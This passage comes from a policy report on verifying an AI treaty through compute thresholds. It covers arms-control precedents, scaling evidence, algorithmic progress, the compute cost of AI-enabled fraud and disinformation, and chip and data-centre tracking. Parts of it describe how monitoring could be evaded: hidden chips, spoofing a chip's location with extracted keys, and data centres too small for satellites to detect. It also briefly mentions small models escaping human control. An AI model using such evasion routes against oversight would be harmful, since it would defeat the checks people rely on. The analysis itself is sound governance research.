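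Unlike SALT I's failure, this one came from weak detection of fissile material outside declared sites (low d in the earlier worked example). The material itself remained closely tied to the danger throughout (high r).

### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, directly bans biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, rather than regulating a proxy. This makes it highly relevant to the risk. But other states have little to count, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample and the same microbes are used in both vaccine research and weapons. The convention also has no inspectorate.

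The Soviet Union co-sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. States later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and business secrets.

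The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bans by purpose, so any toxic chemical is illegal if someone intends it as a weapon. But it adds three lists of chemicals, with amounts that trigger declarations and inspections. The chemicals on the strictest list have almost no civilian use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. For common industrial chemicals on the third list, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and becomes open to inspection above 200 tonnes. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes of weapons that members had declared.

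The lists have gaps. Chlorine is not on them because industry uses so much of it, yet international investigators concluded that Syrian forces used it as a weapon years after Syria had joined the treaty. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 was not listed either. Both uses were still illegal because the general ban covered them.

This combination may be the most useful precedent for AI. A treaty could forbid building or using a model for certain purposes, and use thresholds to decide where inspectors look. A developer below a compute threshold would avoid routine inspection but would still be forbidden to build a weapon.

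### Why states refuse inspectors

In most of these cases, a better measure would have required more access. Coe and Vaynman argue that the cost of this access is the main reason why arms control is rare. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another watches it. An attempt to arm succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Success becomes public at once, so a cheat is found out with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if:

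[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the surplus a deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most the watching state can offer as a reward. G is what the cheat would gain from being armed instead of punished, and k is what it loses by making the attempt itself. With invented values of S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the watching state must detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If the weapon were more valuable and G rose to 80, that minimum would rise to 67%.

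Spies and satellites can sometimes detect cheating without inspections. When they can't, the arming state must give the watching state more access. This creates a transparency-security tradeoff, because access that exposes cheating can also reveal information the watching state could exploit. A deal is then possible only if exposing cheating takes less access than would tempt the watching state to exploit what it learns.

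Even an honest state may resist inspections that would expose its military weakness. Between the world wars, limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because civilian factories and aircraft could quickly be put to military use. Britain resisted them, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

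Narrower checks can also ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty used narrower checks. At one Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors could still have missed some violations, but both sides judged the risk acceptable.

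Coe and Vaynman also compare two stages at which a treaty could stop a nuclear programme. A ban on producing fissile material requires inspections at a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning the material into weapons would require access to many military bases, where a small team could do the work quickly and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. For AI, the choice between watching large data centres and testing models is similar. By this reasoning, it is often better for a treaty to regulate an early stage of production, because inspectors need to see less.

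The evidence for the theory comes from historical cases, which rarely isolate a single cause. For instance, the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964 and failed to get one, but reached SALT I eight years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but the rockets had also changed. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles, so even a clear photograph might not have shown whether a rocket was a weapon. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch pads.

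### Civilian and military uses

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, but this hinders arms control much more in some cases than in others. Political scientists have classified 24 military technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more unrelated secrets in the process when integration is high.

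| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: several agreements | Warships: agreements with no inspections or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Anti-satellite weapons have been hard to limit by treaty, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on these weapons between 1978 and 1989, and all failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

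The same researchers expect AI to fall into that category, since military and civilian software look alike and both will be widespread. They suggest that states agree on rules for behaviour instead and accept that they would discover violations only after the damage was done, but that would be too late for the worst dangers of AI.

Coe and Vaynman's pessimism applies most strongly to treaties that permit civilian AI and forbid military AI. A cap on all large training runs avoids the need to tell the two apart. They mention a similar option for the 1920s, a ban on making any motorised vehicle, civilian or military. Spies could have verified it without inspections, but nobody wanted to give up cars and lorries. A general cap on compute would also be easier to verify, but it would hold back medicine and science as well as weapons.

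### What Baker infers for AI

Baker is more hopeful, though his claim is narrower. He considers rules on training with large numbers of specialised chips, verified by mechanisms built into the chips. He argues that, with enough preparation, the obstacles would be no worse than those nuclear negotiators overcame.

Baker first considers the obstacle of secrecy. A treaty might require states to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers even disclosed those of their missile bases. Developers would also want assurance that inspections would not expose their data or code, so Baker's conclusion depends on methods that protect privacy. He estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules covered only compute-intensive development in data centres. The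 IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

His other recommendation is to start early with an incomplete system that states can expand. Nuclear safeguards began with research reactors and later covered every nuclear facility in a country. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could adopt the promise in START not to interfere with satellites, which would make remote monitoring of data centres more reliable.

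The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but they have also faced few serious attempts to cheat. This may be because they deterred cheating or because few states wanted to cheat. Baker acknowledges that the comparison is also weak because governments currently worry less about AI than about nuclear war and will accept less disruption to verify a treaty. In addition, the Additional Protocol strengthened nuclear inspections only after Iraq had nearly succeeded in cheating. A gradual approach to AI would have to leave time for such a correction before the first serious failure.

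### The limits of the comparison with fissile material

Compute, like fissile material, is physical, scarce and necessary. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for an explosive chain reaction, although designers can reduce the amount they use somewhat and the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms may always have been too high. By contrast, algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount of compute needed for a dangerous capability, and nobody has found a comparable minimum.

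A falling compute requirement would make an inspectorate's job much harder. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a hidden project would need about 7,900 of them to finish within a year. Two years later it would need about 880, and after four years about 100. The "significant quantity" of chips would have shrunk by a factor of about 80, and an inventory error too small to matter at the start could conceal a whole project.

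Chips can also be reused for one training run after another, whereas plutonium in one bomb is not available for another. This makes chips more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, where the product depends on the number of machines, their efficiency and the time they run. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took account of all three. It limited the country to 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment at its main plant, all of an old type, and restricted research on better ones for several years. An AI treaty on the same model would restrict chips and also research into more efficient training. The research restrictions would be much harder to verify than Iran's, because a new training method may be a few pages of mathematics rather than a machine that inspectors can find.

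Every additional bomb requires more fissile material, but a trained model can be copied without further training. In this respect a dangerous model is more like a microbe, and inspectors cannot tell how many copies exist by measuring what went into making the model.

Baker recognises part of the problem and recommends lowering compute thresholds as methods improve. Past treaties suggest this would be hard to do in time.

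| Original rule | What it missed | Repair | Years from rule to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Cruisers, small carriers | London treaty, 1930 | 8 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Multiple warheads per missile | START I, 1991 | 19 |
| Comprehensive nuclear safeguards, 1972 | Undeclared facilities | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 25 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Secret programmes | None | – |
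| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Unlisted nerve agents | Longer list, 2020 | 27 |

At the illustrative rate above, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 6,000 in the eight years it took to repair the naval rules, so negotiators could not wait for a new treaty each time the threshold needed to change. The chemical lists are the nearest precedent, because members can change them without ratifying a new agreement. The new entries took effect about two years after the Salisbury attack, but even that would be slow for compute, since the amount needed would fall ninefold in that time. A workable treaty would probably need a threshold that falls on a fixed schedule unless the parties agree to stop it.

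## Statistical evidence: how well training compute tracks capability and risk

The right rate for lowering a compute threshold on a schedule depends on how closely training compute tracks danger. That depends on how training compute relates to what a model can do, and how what a model can do relates to the resulting harm. Researchers have gathered a good deal of data on the first relationship, though with large gaps, and far less on the second.

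### Evidence that more compute gives better models

The case for compute began with scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. In 2020 they found that a language model's loss on unseen text falls smoothly as its developers increase the model's size, its training data and its compute. A widely used version from 2022 is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the error that no amount of scaling would remove, and researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For illustration, if α and β are both 0.3 and a developer uses ten times as much compute by making N and D each about 3.2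 times larger, the last two terms shrink by about 29%. A tenfold increase in compute therefore brings a predictable but fairly modest drop in error.

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines how training compute relates to capabilities, using data on 231 language models. Larger training runs clearly reach a lower loss, but compute has a weaker relationship with average scores over many tasks and does not reliably predict the score on any single one. This is a problem for a treaty because governments are likely to worry about a few specific abilities, such as designing a pathogen, and average scores may be a poor guide to those.

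Meta's Llama 3 models allow a cleaner comparison because methods had little time to improve between releases. Meta released eight text-only versions, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, over eight months in 2024. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* uses these models to estimate how much extra compute raises test scores. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as this estimate predicted.

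Training compute has grown about 100-million-fold in a decade, and language models have improved greatly. Better methods and data account for part of that improvement, so compute is much more informative for comparing models from the same year than models built several years apart.

### Reasoning training and GPT-5

The relationship has become weaker since 2024. According to a 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pre-training, the first large run in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. The usual count adds pre-training and post-training operations together as if all were equally valuable, but reasoning training now brings much larger gains per operation than pre-training.

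The paper's main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the paper argues that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not published the figures, so this estimate is a best guess, as is the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Some of the gain comes from inference, because o1-high computes for longer before it answers.

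The Chinese company DeepSeek has disclosed more. Its R1-Zero model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over the first 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Training a model to reason would add little to the total compute that a treaty limits. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and another 10% of that for reasoning training, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵, still just below a limit of 10²⁶. But the model might have become far better at the kind of reasoning a dangerous project needs.

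Part of this problem may be temporary. Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Once reasoning training makes up most of the total, developers can't keep increasing it without substantially raising the total, so further gains will again be reflected in measured training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought the rapid growth in reasoning training could not last much more than another year.

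By then, the effect had reached OpenAI's flagship model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on tasks such as coding and search.

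They illustrate the saving with rough costs. With older methods, a developer might spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, spending $20 million and $2 million would give the same overall performance. Under a treaty that relied on training compute, the second model would count as about one-ninth the size of the first.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence against compute as a measure of capability than it first seems, because the estimate of its training compute covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of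 2025*. A limit on individual training runs would not cover these experiments, but a limit on a country's chips would constrain them, so the chip limit may be more relevant to risk in this respect, even though it is cruder.

Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute again, once the company had learned to scale up post-training. Shortages of good training data could prevent that. More compute did not guarantee a better model. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used over three times as much compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat rival companies' best models, most of which had used less.

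### Compute outside the count

Other methods improve a model with compute that the usual count leaves out. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly this way, using Behemoth as the teacher. A regulator that counts only the student's training run misses most of the compute behind the student's abilities.

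Developers can also use one model to write training material for another. GPT-4o, for example, wrote synthetic data for the weaker model phi-4, and generating it accounted for about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, an unusually high share. Reinforcement learning often depends on a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers. Developers may generate millions of answers to train the reward model, and Epoch AI notes that current rules do not count this compute.

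Erben and colleagues propose that a model's training compute total include computation that directly updates the final model's parameters and computation that produces training material specific to the model's current state. They exclude computation that produces material other projects could reuse.

A count of training compute should include more than updates to the parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for a single move but only about 10¹¹ to train on that move. Counting only the updates would have covered about 0.2% of the total.

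| Use of compute | Counted under the proposed rule? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training of the final model | Yes |
| Games the model plays against itself for training | Yes |
| Running a teacher model during distillation | Yes |
| Training the teacher model | No |
| Reusable synthetic data | No |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

The rule excludes synthetic data generation, which the EU AI Act's recitals list among the activities that count toward training compute. This is partly because a developer may generate 100 answers and keep only the best, so the same piece of text can take very different amounts of compute to produce. The paper also recommends that a developer who combines ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, should report 10²⁵ and not 10²⁶. It concedes that companies could exploit this to hide compute,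 and that regulators would then have to revise the rule.

This may be acceptable for a regulator who mainly wants comparable figures from different companies. Excluding the teacher's training would be a more serious gap in a treaty. If states capped new runs at 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could still distil a model that someone had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the cap took effect, and only the student's run would count. The parties would need a separate rule for these older models.

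Even a complete count of training compute would not cover capability gains made after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, turns a general language model into a much more capable programming assistant by connecting it to external tools and databases. OpenAI's o3 also performs better with tools than without them, with the same training compute. Users can also pay for more inference, letting the model reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. Erben and colleagues would leave inference out of thresholds for developers because it mostly happens later and is run by other people. If the treaty aims to prevent harm, that exclusion is a reason to add a second rule covering large amounts of inference.

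### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress gradually weakens any fixed compute threshold, but its speed is very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The best-known estimate, a factor of 3, comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of models released from 2012 to 2023. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI risk research group where Barnett also works.

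Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates, including later ones by Ho and colleagues and by Whitfill and colleagues. Its author's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction factor | Stated range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 | Pre-training |
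| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2–50 | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20 | 7–40 | Mostly pre-training |
| MIRI, median | 16 | – | Includes post-training |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60 | – | Includes post-training |
| Epoch AI's author, best guess | 10 | 2–50 | All training |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different training methods and periods. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025, when reasoning training was spreading, so it should find faster progress than a study of pre-training up to 2023.

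The choice of average also matters. For each level of capability, MIRI's author selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, drew a line through them and measured how steeply it fell. The median line gives a factor of 16. A weighted average across capability levels gives 60, but the author chose the weights subjectively. He expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

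Lines like these are often based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements kept falling at that rate for a year, they would shrink by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, which is implausible. Results also depend on which capability level researchers choose. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that in image recognition, an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant because early models could reach it by using more compute, while with a hard target almost all the gain appears to come from algorithms.

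Some statistical models that use all the data at once assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption could badly distort the results, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than one such model found. Any method can also overstate progress if developers tune their AI models to the tests.

Leaving out some of the compute can also inflate the estimates. If researchers count only the student's training run, distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Small developers can catch up quickly partly because they can learn from larger models, and distillation doesn't let the student go beyond what its teacher makes possible. If a treaty stopped the largest runs, there would be no new teachers, and progress towards capabilities that no model yet has would probably be slower than the rates in the table.

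To see the consequences for a threshold, suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. The requirement will fall a hundredfold, to 10²⁴ FLOP, in 2 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly reduction factor | FLOP needed after one year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
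| 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |

A treaty lasting five years would therefore face a hundredfold drop at every rate in the table. The rate still matters a great deal for a schedule. If the parties lowered their threshold by a factor of 3 each year but the true factor was 10, then after two years the threshold would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP while the dangerous capability needed only 10²⁴, so a project could comply while using eleven times as much compute as it needed.

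The calculation assumes that progress would continue at the same pace under a treaty. Whether it would depends on what drives progress. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times from the LSTM to a modern transformer. Most of that gain comes from two innovations that work better at larger scale.

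If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas actually comes from using more compute, and a cap would slow algorithmic progress as well. Compute and algorithms would then be complements in Holmström and Milgrom's sense, which favours a strict rule. But Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Better data may explain much of the progress instead, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap. A writer at Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter, but finds better data the more likely reason why models had recently improved without much growth in training compute. A cap would probably slow the decline in compute requirements without stopping it. Barnett concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more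 than a few months.

Algorithmic progress calls for a lower threshold only if the aim is to catch every model with a given capability. Erben and colleagues instead want the EU to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they recommended raising its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep tracking the most advanced models, a threshold would have to rise four- or fivefold each year, as training compute does. Starting from 10²⁶, it would reach at least 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. A threshold tied to a fixed capability would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ over the same period, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in the table. A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger needs the falling threshold, so regulators' experience with thresholds that track the most advanced models is only partly relevant to it.

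Erben and colleagues also thought that compute thresholds would become useless for prevention if companies stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this shift at the time. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 describes a partly similar shift, though OpenAI's overall use of compute kept growing.

### From capability to harm

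Even if compute predicted capabilities perfectly, treaty drafters would still need to know which capabilities cause harm. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) asks how much computing power an attacker would need. Puri first collected test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

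He then estimated the computing needed to run AI versions of four kinds of attack, most modelled on a past case. One was a disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum, in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks. Another was a fraud against the network equipment company Ubiquiti, which lost more than $46 million in 2015 to criminals who impersonated its employees. The others were scams using cloned voices and the mass production of fake nude images for blackmail.

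Puri divided each campaign into steps such as writing an email or generating an image, and measured the work each step took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He repeated the calculation with different message lengths, model sizes and deadlines, then widened the range tenfold in both directions to allow for what he had left out. A single V100 or a high-end Apple computer would be enough for most of the estimates. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest, and he says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

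The study shows that these attacks would take little compute to run, but not that they would succeed. Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models of that size can carry out such campaigns. Other experiments suggest that they could carry out at least parts of one. One experiment found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters could be more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other studies, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. Puri also measured the compute needed to run models rather than to train them, and a small model may have taken a great deal of compute to train.

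Lowering the threshold enough to stop the attacks would also cover the work of many ordinary users. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins, a typical piece of biomedical research, takes between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, which an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in 4 to 42 minutes. Training a system that recommends advertisements takes about ten times as much compute.

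Puri goes further, claiming that every ordinary task he examined needs more compute than any of the attacks. This seems too strong, because his own figure for a call centre's daily transcription is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so an attack that used a 7-billion-parameter model to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each would need roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. But his main point holds for the larger tasks, and the overlap in compute between ordinary tasks and attacks is enough to make a lower limit impractical.

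The study concerns fraud, blackmail and disinformation, while most proposed AI treaties aim to prevent much larger disasters. Its results are a good reason not to expect a compute treaty to reduce ordinary crime, but they are weak evidence about whether small models could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. Puri thinks designing a deadly pathogen might need little compute too. An attacker would still need a laboratory to make the pathogen, so controls on biological materials could help where a compute limit does not.

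Dangerous capabilities may spread soon after they first appear. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card lag behind the most advanced models by a year or less on several general measures. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, a limit on training compute would have to work before the first open model with such a capability appears, because anyone with a suitable computer could then run a copy.

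### What training compute omits

Two models with the same training compute and the same capabilities can carry very different risks. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts, as OpenAI did when it found people using its models for cyberattacks. A company that publishes the weights loses this control. In 2019, people downloaded the image generator DeepNude more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared elsewhere after the original page closed.

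The number of users also affects risk. Suppose 100 million people use a model through a company's website, and one in a million wants to launch an attack. If the safeguards stop 95% of those 100 people, five get the help they want. A second model with the same training compute has 10 million users, but its weights are public and it has no effective safeguards. All ten of its malicious users get help, twice as many as with the first. A threshold based on training compute would treat the two models alike.

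The harm from a given capability also changes over time. Erben and colleagues point out that a dangerous model may become less so as other AI systems help defend against it and society adapts. Defence is easier against some dangers than others, so a single threshold cannot fit them all well. Spam filters have kept up with spammers for decades, but Puri notes that it may be much easier to make a biological weapon with AI than to develop a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population.

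### Hooker's critique and the replies

The computer scientist Sara Hooker raised many of these objections in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published in 2024, before reasoning models became widespread. She argued that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, with smaller models often beating larger ones. She also thought that the American and European thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ FLOP had no clear scientific basis, and that fixed numbers could soon become obsolete. The spread of reasoning training has since strengthened her case, particularly her objection that training compute does not account for other sources of capability.

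Erben and colleagues accept much of this but think compute thresholds remain useful, mainly because a threshold only has to identify models worth examining. Heim and Koessler gave it the same role as an initial filter. The joint essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers similarly argues that the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear where developers use the most compute. A filter can therefore work quite well even if it does a poor job of ranking the models it selects. EU law separately addresses Hooker's objection that small models can be dangerous by letting the European Commission designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Erben and colleagues also recommend regular reviews to keep the threshold up to date.

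These replies are fairly convincing for the EU, where a regulator can demand documents and examine a model that the threshold missed. They are less convincing for a treaty that only bans training above a certain amount of compute. Its parties could copy the regular reviews by agreeing in advance on a schedule for changing the limit, although they might choose the wrong rate because algorithmic progress is uncertain. The power to designate smaller models would be harder to copy, because one state would have to let others examine a model that complied with the compute limit.

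## Technical tests: can chips, facilities and training runs be verified?

Lowering a threshold on schedule helps only if inspectors can find the projects it newly covers. They can check three things: the chip supply, data centres and training records. These checks differ greatly in how well they work and in how quickly they become less effective as the forbidden project gets smaller.

### Chips

Chip tracking is promising because so few companies make the parts. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and could halt production if they lost track.

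*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a chip registry might work. Cameras would watch the key machines in each factory. The silicon wafers then go to other companies, which cut them into chips and package them. More firms do this work than make the wafers, so each would have to account for what it received, and the last holder would be responsible for anything that went missing. A directory would link each finished chip's unique number to its owner, who would have to report any sale or damage. Inspectors would test the directory by asking to see chips chosen at random.

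For now, researchers have to infer who owns AI chips from outside sources. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and news of large purchases. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, these data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to a specific company. Chinese owners hold 1.12 million of the rest, and smaller and unknown owners hold 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

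A million missing chips would be only 5% of the total, but they would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. A registry can therefore be almost complete and still miss enough hardware for a serious violation. The absolute number of missing chips is what matters, and it can grow even while the percentage falls.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is or who uses it. Epoch AI has located the data centres that house only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres. Its ownership figures exclude smuggled chips and usually count a chip when the manufacturer delivers it, often to a server assembler rather than the final user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the owner is often not the developer. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added separate estimates of who uses the chips.

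Concentrated ownership makes verification easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Inspectors could cover most of the total by dealing with these five American companies. China would be harder to cover, because Epoch AI treats all Chinese owners as a single group.

Barnett expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than those already sold. A government that expected a ban might stockpile chips, and it might refuse to let inspectors count those in military data centres. If the registry covered all new production, this hidden stock could not grow, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden sites would then be necessary only when the treaty began. The old chips would gradually wear out, but until then better algorithms would let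 each of them do more.

A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, but MIRI's *Summary* warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract this key from current chips. A state with the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so great powers would still want inspectors to visit.

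### Facilities

Satellite images can show an AI data centre's cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Epoch AI uses permits or news reports to decide where to look for these features, so the method works best for sites that have already attracted attention. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts (MW), which could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

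The best public evidence on how small a data centre satellites can reveal comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four of the smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

This is weak evidence for a precise limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, and four small sites are very few. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

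Heat is a physical reason to expect some such limit, however. A 10 MW site gives off so much heat that it usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out. Lower-power data centres can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

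| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any mid-sized business |

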